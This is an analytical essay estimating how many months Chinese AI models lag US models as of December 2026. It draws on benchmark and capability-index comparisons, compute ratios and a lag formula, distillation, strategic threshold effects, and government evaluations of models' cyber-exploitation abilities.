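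Tuning to public benchmarks probably explains part of this, but the ranking of American models also changes between public and private tests. In CAISI's results, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but trailed it by 17 on the private PortBench. PortBench tests porting a whole program to another language, which is a different skill from fixing the reported bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, and a model can be better at one without being tuned for it. So a large gap between public and private scores suggests tuning but doesn't prove it.

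A Chinese developer might reasonably distrust the results of CAISI's private tests, because the agency is part of the US government and outsiders can't inspect the questions. CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation also included a statement from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

CAISI replies that it fixed its list of tests in advance, but those tests could still have happened to suit American models. The better reply is that Epoch's index also places V4 Pro next to GPT-5, so it is hard to attribute the eight-month gap to bias at CAISI.

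Testers also differ in **elicitation**, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance. They can try several prompts, give the model better tools or let it work for longer. UK AISI did little of this for individual models. It acknowledged that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, as quoted by a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Kimi K3 performs significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models*.

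The same commenter objects that the institutes' limit on how much text K3 could process included text the model had already processed and stored. The commenter estimates that 100 million tokens, or chunks of text, were therefore equivalent to only about 5 million in other tests. From personal experience, the commenter ranks K3 between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws. If that were right, K3's lag in hacking would have been between one and seven weeks. One user's impression is weak evidence against the findings of two government institutes, but the objection to the limit is fair, and better elicitation might have shortened the official lag.

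scaling01 thinks that limited elicitation pushes the lag the other way. Evaluators rarely have the money or time to get the best out of any model, and the essay suggests that this hides some of the American lead. It also argues that the usual scores ignore how much computing each answer takes, and K3 needed more of it than its American rivals. Nobody seems to have measured how large these effects are, so they are a reason for a wider range, not for a longer estimate.

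Outsiders can't test a model before its release, so the published lag can differ from the real one. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, while a Chinese company releases an equally good model in July, as soon as it is ready. The published lag would be four months, but the real lag would be six. An error of this size is realistic, since Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were holding back their strongest models in July because they were unsure what the law would allow, and adds that their longer safety testing could account for another month.

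Later scores fit the suspicion that American companies were holding models back. Epoch's score for the best American model rose from 160 for Fable 5 in June to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, gaining as much in five months as the frontier had previously gained in a year. Faster research could also explain the jump, but either way K3 looked closest to the frontier just before the frontier moved a long way. Comparing released models would misstate the gap by less if Chinese companies were also holding models back, but there is much less public information about that.

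### Why a 3% gap doesn't mean a few weeks

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell to 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Stanford University has put the gap at 2.7%. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

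A percentage gap depends mostly on how hard the tests are, so a 3% gap does not by itself show that the models are nearly equal or only a few weeks apart. The table below uses CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. The last column gives the difference as a share of Mythos Preview's score.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8% | 95.0% | None |
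| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% | 2% |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad) | 74.5% | 83.0% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 16% |
| PortBench (porting software) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 48% |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 63% |

Every row compares the same two models, so the lag between the two countries can't explain why the percentages differ from row to row. On the easier tests, both models get nearly everything right, which leaves little room for a gap. GLM-5.2 is 6% behind on average across the first four rows and 19% behind across all six. A leaderboard could therefore show China catching up simply because the benchmarks were becoming too easy, and show the gap widening again when someone replaced them with harder ones.

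Percentages are even less useful on scales that have no natural zero, such as Elo ratings and the two capability indices. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a gap of 37%. On Epoch's scale the same two models are only about 6% apart, though neither organisation has made a mistake. Epoch could add 1,000 points to every model's score and every benchmark's difficulty without changing its predictions, but the gap would fall below 1%.

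To convert any of these gaps into months, we would need to know when the leading American model had the Chinese model's current score on the same tests, and headline percentages don't include that date. A falling percentage on an unchanged set of difficult tests would still be good evidence that the lag was shrinking. The fall that Bloomberg Intelligence found in June may partly reflect a shrinking lag, because GLM-5.2 came out that month, but it doesn't show how many months remained.

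### The lag in December 2026

Moonshot introduced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It scored 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). K3 had scored 57 in the summer and trailed by three points. Moonshot is unlikely to have released a successor that was ten points worse, so Artificial Analysis probably changed its tests in between, and the two gaps aren't comparable.

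EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro matched an American model within 93 days on a new measure called the Progress Index, but it does not name the American model or explain the measure, so the report is weak evidence for a three-month lag. Epoch and CAISI, whose methods are public, do not seem to have published a score for K3.1 Pro by early December.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. A larger model, GLM-5.5, was due the same month, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that it may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. People familiar with the matter blamed the delay on American companies' defences against distillation and a new US rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts Chinese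 access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses that access entirely.

Delays like these directly increase the lag. Suppose a Chinese model is five months behind on the day of its release and no other Chinese company releases a better one. After six months without a successor, the lag is 11 months, and after 12 months it is 17. The real effect should be smaller because several Chinese companies release strong models, but the two companies facing these delays made GLM-5.2 and K3.

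A figure of nine months began to circulate in the same week. Ahmed's (2026) Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, used "up to nine months" in its headline on 27 November. It is unclear where the number came from. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* had described the same pressures that month, but that doesn't show it was the source. The headline is about what may happen to Chinese models, so the figure should count as a warning rather than a measurement.

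Nine months is nevertheless a plausible upper limit for the current lag. K3 scored just below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March. If no Chinese model has improved on K3 since July, the lag on 5 December is nine months.

K3.1 Pro probably improved on K3. At Moonshot's earlier pace of 13.8 points a year, it would have gained almost four points in the 14 weeks after K3 and scored about 161 on Epoch's index. This would put it level with Mythos Preview, from April, and just above Fable 5, from June. Counting from those two releases gives a lag of six to eight months in early December. Adding the six weeks since K3.1 Pro came out to the 93 days that EconoTimes reports would instead give a lag of about four and a half months.

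The forward-looking lag is likely to be longer. Fable 5.2 scored 174, almost 17 points above K3, and Epoch found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. If Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year from K3's release, it would reach 174 around October 2027, nearly 11 months after Anthropic did. The new restrictions could delay that, and a breakthrough in software efficiency could speed it up.

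As of December 2026, a defensible estimate is that released Chinese models are four to nine months behind released US models in general capability, most likely six to eight. This lag measures how long ago US models reached the level that Chinese models have now. A Chinese model can still match the frontier in some kinds of coding.

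## How many months is a ratio of inputs worth?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and its best models are six to eight months ahead. A formula converts the compute ratio into months, based on how fast AI is growing. At recent growth rates, a ratio of seven is worth between 10 and 20 months. The actual gap is smaller, partly because no single American company has all of America's chips and partly because Chinese developers can copy ideas and learn from American models.

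### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the latest national shares, from October 2026. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about 7 to 1 and may be rising. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts the United States' share of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

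AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* had forecast a smaller gap. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the chips suited to advanced AI and China about 15%, or 5 to 1, and projected that those shares would stay about the same through 2027.

Analysts usually count compute in **H100-equivalents**, which weight each chip by its arithmetic speed compared with Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's sources of compute and reaches about 2.8 million. Legal imports make up 460,000 of these, smuggled chips 452,000 and Chinese-made chips 904,000. Chinese companies rent the remaining million or so in other countries through the cloud. If the United States could use everything else in the world's stock of about 20 million, its advantage would be 6 to 1. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, which would put the ratio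 between 10 to 1 and 3 to 1.

Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 is roughly a third of its total for China, which implies a total of about two million. ChinaTalk's figure without the rented chips is 1.8 million, so the two estimates of what is physically in China are fairly close.

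The ratio also changes with the unit. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. It bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at running models for users. An inspector estimating how many AI workers China could run would therefore want a different count from one estimating how much training it could do.

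The gap is widest when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. That count leaves out smuggled chips and any compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* used the same database but counted gigawatts of electricity instead of computing power, which put the Chinese share at about 11%.

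### One country, many projects

Each developer trains its own models, so a country's total compute matters less for training than it seems to. When the AI Futures Project made its estimate, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%, so a country with less compute could catch up by putting more of it into one project.

In a scenario the project has published, the Chinese government starts gathering two-thirds of the country's compute, or 10% of the world's, into a single national effort in 2026. American compute stays scattered, and the leading American project has 15–20% of the world's total. The United States has five times as much compute as China, but its leading project has at most twice as much as the Chinese one.

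More recent figures give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Google owned about a quarter of the total but probably gave DeepMind, its AI laboratory, less than half of that, since it also rents out chips and runs services such as recommendations. If China now has 10% of the world's compute and put two-thirds of it into one project, OpenAI would have about twice as much as that project. If China somehow pooled everything on ChinaTalk's list, the project would have more than OpenAI did.

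Pooling on that scale would be difficult. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use rented foreign chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A commenter on the article thinks legal limits on exporting users' data are the bigger obstacle. Chips inside China are also scattered. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China would need about 25 sites like Horinger to hold two million H100-equivalents. Experiments and user traffic can run at separate sites without much trouble, so the scattering would mainly hurt the largest training runs.

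| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Five US owners to all Chinese owners, without smuggled or rented chips | about 14:1 |
| US to China, Parrack | 9:1 |
| US to China, compute acquired since 2022, Epoch AI | 7:1 |
| Rest of the world to China, with smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk | 6:1 |
| US to China in 2024, AI Futures Project | 5:1 |
| Leading US laboratory to a Chinese counterpart, Parrack | 3.5:1 |
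| Leading US project to a pooled Chinese one, AI Futures Project's scenario | 1.5:1 to 2:1 |
| OpenAI to everything on ChinaTalk's list | 0.6:1 |

The 3.5 to 1 ratio is probably the most useful of these figures for comparing the best models, because China has not pooled its compute and Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all train their own models. The national ratios are better for comparing how much AI each country could run in its economy or armed forces.

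### From a ratio to months

Suppose each side's compute grows by a factor of $G$ every year, and the follower always has $1/R$ as much as the leader. If the leader has $K$ today, the follower has $K/R$ today and $(K/R)\,G^t$ after $t$ years. The follower therefore reaches $K$ when $G^t=R$, which takes

$$L=\frac{\ln R}{\ln G}\text{ years.}$$

The lag is the number of years of growth needed to make up the ratio. If the ratio $R$ equals the annual growth factor $G$, the lag is exactly one year. With a fifth of the compute and fourfold annual growth, it is $\ln 5/\ln 4=1.16$ years, or about 14 months. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio, a ratio of 25 is worth only twice as many months as a ratio of 5.

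Software efficiency improves along with the supply of chips, and capability depends on **effective compute**, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. If software efficiency triples every year and both sides get each improvement at the same time, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year, and the lag for a ratio of 5 falls to $\ln 5/\ln 12=0.65$ years, or about eight months.

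When shared progress speeds up both states, the follower needs fewer months to reach the leader's current level, even though the leader still has five times as much effective compute. This is one reason why people who measure the gap in ratios and people who measure it in months can disagree about whether the follower is catching up.

The fourfold growth rate fits the leading laboratories reasonably well. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total compute has grown more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The tripling of software efficiency is an illustrative assumption. The table shows the lag in months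 under each growth rate.

| Ratio | Compute only, 3.3× a year | Compute only, 4× a year | Compute and shared software, 12× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| 7.2 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 9 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

Parrack's "multiyear lead" in compute is roughly the bottom left figure. China would need almost two years to acquire the compute that the United States has now, if China's stock also grew 3.3 times a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that new chip sales have grown more slowly than the total stock, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock's growth slowed to that rate too, a ratio of 9 would be worth 29 months, because China would take longer to reach the current US level.

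### Why Chinese models are closer than the chips suggest

If we use the national ratio of inputs and ignore software, we would expect Chinese models to be about 20 months behind. The measured lag is six to eight months. The prediction falls to 11 months if we use the ratio between leading laboratories instead, and their growth rate instead of the world's. It falls to six months if we also allow for shared software.

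In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts American laboratories' lead at six to nine months and American compute at roughly seven times China's. For those figures to fit the formula, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 13 to 49 a year. The lower end is just above the 12 in the table, but the upper end would require software to improve more than tenfold a year. More likely, the national ratio is the wrong one for predicting when a model will appear.

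Shared software needs explaining, though, because companies don't give competitors their best methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at whether developers with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference. Some Chinese companies face a gap at least that large. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined.

A developer with fewer chips could try to invent better methods faster than its richer rivals. Scarcity gives it a reason to, and a large laboratory may avoid risky ideas because a failed training run costs it more. Chinese companies have produced good ideas of this kind. Chan described two of them in testimony to a US congressional committee. One is a DeepSeek method that reduces the work a model does to process long texts, which Z.ai then adopted. The other is a Moonshot design that handles up to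 a million tokens with much less computing and memory.

Epoch still thinks richer laboratories probably innovate faster. Testing an idea takes compute, and experiments use most of AI companies' compute. Some inventions also save more compute at larger scales, which favours whoever can train the largest models. Pay probably matters too, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

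The AI Futures Project argues that China might eventually have two to four times as many AI researchers, but that they would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. In the project's model, even a thousandfold increase in top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold. If compute limits research that severely, better staffing can't make up for a large shortage of chips.

Copying looks more promising, because the follower doesn't have to discover what works. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, companies publish papers, and anyone can learn something about a model by using it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training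 compute.

But copying takes time. Epoch points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently couldn't copy everything. Ideas also travel in both directions, particularly when Chinese companies publish theirs. For these reasons, Epoch doubts that copying could offset a tenfold difference in compute.

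Distillation is different because it mainly helps the side that is behind. DeepSeek trained small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. On a set of difficult science questions, the resulting models matched others trained with several times more compute. On mathematics problems, they matched models trained with at least a hundred times more.

Such a large difference between two tests is a reason to doubt the bigger number, so Epoch looks for cases that cover a wider range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, although distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation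 can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold.

Distillation needs little data. About four billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a student model can be too small to learn everything. On the same science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work, and a company that wants strong reasoning still has to train its model by trial and error.

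Epoch concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up for the shortfall, though a breakthrough could change that. This is compatible with Chinese models being only six to eight months behind, because a follower that grows as fast as the leader can stay behind indefinitely and still be close in time.

We can add these effects to the formula. Let $D$ be the factor by which distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute, $d$ the delay in years before the follower adopts new methods, and $s$ the factor by which software efficiency grows each year. Then

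$$L=\frac{\ln R-\ln D+d\ln s}{\ln G}.$$

With $s$ at 3 and $G$ at 12, a seven-month delay in copying adds about three months to the lag, while a threefold gain from distillation subtracts about five. A company with a tenth of the compute would be nine months behind, and one with the 3.5-to-1 disadvantage would be four. The measured lag lies between these two figures, but this only weakly supports the formula, since we could get almost any lag by adjusting $D$ and $d$.

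By November 2026, two months after US agencies made their accusations against six Chinese companies, Ahmed was listing a "distillation crackdown" among the reasons that Chinese models might fall further behind. Distillation is an ordinary technique, as OpenAI's mini models show, so the dispute is about using a rival's model without permission. The formula suggests that if distillation triples a Chinese developer's effective compute, losing it entirely would add about five months to the lag. The full effect would take time to appear, because developers could keep using the answers they had already collected. American companies could also keep their best models private, but they would lose customers.

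### From months back to a ratio

A lag in months can also contain an unstated ratio. The clearest example comes from METR, an organisation that times skilled people on mostly software tasks to work out AI models' time horizons. Plotting the best models' time horizons against their release dates gives a doubling time. In January, METR (2026) reported a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months.

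If the time horizon doubles every $T$ months, a follower that is $L$ months behind can do tasks that are shorter by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}.$$

With a seven-month doubling time, a follower seven months behind the leader can do tasks half as long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November. At that pace, a seven-month lag means the leader can do tasks $2^{7/3.6}$, or about 3.85, times as long as the follower can. The leading public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model seven months behind would manage about 13 hours at the old pace and seven hours at the new one.

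A government that tracked only the lag would see no change, even though the follower's models had gone from doing half as much in one go as the leader's to doing about a quarter as much. To keep the ratio at two, the follower would have to cut its lag from seven months to 3.6.

The ratio of 3.85 is less precise than it looks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the ratio between about 3.4 and 4.5. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affected every model equally would cancel when we divide one model's time horizon by another's. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it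 did, the doubling time could be different.

More seriously, these tasks may not represent ordinary work. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If capability is doubling more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, a seven-month lag leaves the follower less far behind on real work.

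Epoch AI found something similar when it checked whether progress had sped up. The acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Faster progress there doesn't necessarily make a month matter more in other fields.

The speed-up appears on a capability index as well as in time horizons. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is now improving on such an index about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, seven months are worth about 8 points. At twice that pace, they are worth about 16, which is close to the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.2.

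A faster pace should shorten the lag if the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's stays the same. In the formula, a ratio of 3.5 is worth six months when effective compute grows 12-fold a year, but only three months when the same growth takes half as long. If the pace doubled and the lag stayed at six months, the ratio would have risen from 3.5 to about 12. The Chinese lag has not obviously halved since 2025. If the whole American frontier has sped up as much as Anthropic has, a lag of about the same number of months is evidence that China is losing ground.

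### Where the formula breaks

The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader's compute grows by $G_1$ a year and the follower's by $G_2$, the backward- and forward-looking lags differ:

$$\text{backward-looking}=\frac{\ln R}{\ln G_1},\qquad \text{forward-looking}=\frac{\ln R}{\ln G_2}.$$

Suppose the American stock of compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the Chinese stock 2.5-fold. If the ratio starts at 7.2, the backward-looking lag is 20 months and the forward-looking lag is 26 months. The ratio would rise to 12.5 after two years.

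China's own chip production is likely to fall further behind American production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. China can still buy, rent or smuggle foreign chips, so these figures don't directly show how fast its total compute will grow.

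Rented chips, which make up over a third of ChinaTalk's total for China, are particularly exposed to policy. America's November rule on overseas data centres targets them. If China lost all of them, ChinaTalk's ratio would rise from 6 to 1 to 10 to 1. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that would eventually add only two or three months to the lag. The loss might hurt individual companies much more, because the rented chips include some of the best available to Chinese developers.

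Laboratories in the same country can also grow at different rates. In an example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and grow 33% faster than the world as a whole, so their share doubles in two and a half years. The ratio between the leading American and Chinese laboratories could therefore rise while the national ratio stayed at seven, unless Chinese companies also pooled their chips.

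The formula can also fail when a new method appears, because it assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute. A leader that invents a method may jump ahead without adding chips, and a follower may make the same jump by copying it. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although its figure for o1 is partly guesswork. With fourfold annual growth, that difference in compute alone would have put DeepSeek 20 months behind o1, but it released R1 about four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. When methods change, how quickly a company learns the new one can matter more than how many chips it has.

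Companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, which does little to improve the next model. Suppose an American company has 3.5 units of compute and uses 60% of it for customers, while a Chinese company has one unit and uses 30% for customers. The American company has 1.4 units left for research and training and the Chinese company has 0.7, so the ratio that matters for their next models is 2 to 1. With 12-fold growth, the lag is about three months instead of six. The American company could raise the ratio again within a few weeks by moving chips from customers to research.

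## When could a small gap in capability decide the outcome?

Northland's models are six months ahead of Southland's, and the two countries have equal numbers of chips. If the military and economic value of AI rises smoothly with capability, Northland has a slight advantage. But some capabilities may be worth little below a certain level and a great deal above it. A **threshold effect** is a jump in strategic value at such a level. Once Northland passes that level, it has a capability that Southland lacks entirely for the next six months.

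Let $V(c)$ be the strategic value of capability $c$. If $V$ is smooth, a small gap of $\Delta c$ is worth about $V'(c)\,\Delta c$, so halving the gap roughly halves the advantage. If $V$ jumps by $J$ at some level $c^*$, the leader's advantage is at least $J$ from the day it reaches $c^*$ until the follower does. Halving the lead time then halves the length of this period, but the advantage during it is still at least $J$.

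### How long the lead has to last

Northland's advantage ends when Southland crosses the threshold, unless Northland has already turned it into something that will outlast the crossing. It might have disarmed Southland, for example, or built defences that the new capability can't break. If that takes a time $U$, and $L(c^*)$ is the lead at the threshold, the lead can decide the outcome only if

$$L(c^*)>U.$$

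If Northland needs two months, it finishes four months before Southland crosses. If it needs two years, it has done only a quarter of the work when Southland crosses, and Southland has 18 months to protect itself.

$U$ is the time from the day the model has the capability to the day the advantage is secure. It includes noticing what the model can do, deciding to use it, and building any equipment the plan requires. A government that takes three months to decide uses up half of a six-month lead.

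Published lags don't measure $L(c^*)$. The six to eight months estimated for Chinese models is a backward-looking lag in general capability, but the condition depends on the forward-looking lag in one particular capability, which could be much shorter or longer. The lead should also run until the follower can use the capability to protect itself, which may be some time after its first model crosses the threshold.

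Spare compute can give one state a lead over another even when their models are equally good. Suppose Upland and Lowland reach the threshold in the same week, but Upland has 90 units of compute to spare and Lowland has 10. If AI systems can divide the work among themselves, a job that takes Upland two months takes Lowland 18. If Lowland needs to do the same amount of work to defend itself, Upland has an effective lead of 16 months.

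### What the thresholds might be

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a **decisive strategic advantage**, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals or, in his words, to achieve "complete world domination". A capability can be dangerous well short of that. In the earlier example of the commitment problem, a rise of just over 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning a war was enough to make its rival attack.

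*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by people who expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to dominate the rest. One threshold they propose is automated AI research, the point at which AI systems can do most or all of the work of improving AI. They expect any gap to widen from then on, so that even a small lead becomes impossible to close.

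A small lead could also decide the outcome if it let one state run cyberattacks on a very large scale, perhaps large enough to stop an opponent from retaliating. The most consequential capability would be the ability to defeat nuclear deterrence, which works only while an attacker expects a devastating response. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says AI might make it much easier to locate missiles and submarines. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. Amadori and colleagues also list missile defences good enough to undermine deterrence.

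Nuclear deterrence shows how a smooth improvement in capability can produce a sudden change in value. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, each able to destroy an attacker's largest cities. If the attacker has an independent chance $p$ of finding and sinking each submarine, its chance of sinking all ten is $p^{10}$.

| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance of sinking all ten |
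|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising an attack's effectiveness from 90% to 99% could destroy deterrence, even though it looks like a smaller technical improvement than going from 50% to 80%, which leaves deterrence largely intact. But the attacker would have to trust its estimate of 99% without ever having tried the attack, so even a state that had crossed this threshold might not dare to act.

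Overestimating a rival's AI is also dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that merely believing a rival can find one's weapons might undermine deterrence. A state that fears losing its missiles has a reason to keep them ready to launch at short notice and to treat ambiguous warnings as real, even if the rival's AI can't find them.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Cyber capability is one observed case. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not plan to release the model generally. Instead, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted defenders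 to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

An attack needs a flaw and an **exploit**, a working method of using the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits a "step-change" and one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. They were most worried that it could combine its exploits into complete attacks.

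The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar using a simulated company network it had built, called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the test can't show whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

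The evidence that Mythos Preview was a jump in capability is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and found the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Companies in the programme found far more flaws, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

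Anthropic didn't have the capability to itself for long. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models beat that trend by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. GPT-5.5's release changed little in the comparison between states, because both companies are American.

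### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A week later, the British and American institutes published the results of their joint test of K3's hacking skills. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Models score points for each stage of an exploit, the last and most serious of which lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 also attempted "The Last Ones" ten times.

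| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, reached the last stage | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| 32-step attack, average step reached | 17 | 28.5 |
| 32-step attack, complete successes | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The 76% average comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and the other figures come from UK AISI and CAISI. K3's overall score was less than half that of the American models, and only the American models succeeded at the last stage. If most of the strategic value lies in taking control of the target, the overall score makes K3 look much closer to the American models than it was.

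The 32-step attack gives a different impression. K3's average was about the same as the five-month-old Opus 4.6's, but K3 finished once. If the threshold is finishing at all, a Chinese model crossed it within 100 days of Mythos Preview's announcement, but if it is success in at least half the attempts, K3 did not cross it. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

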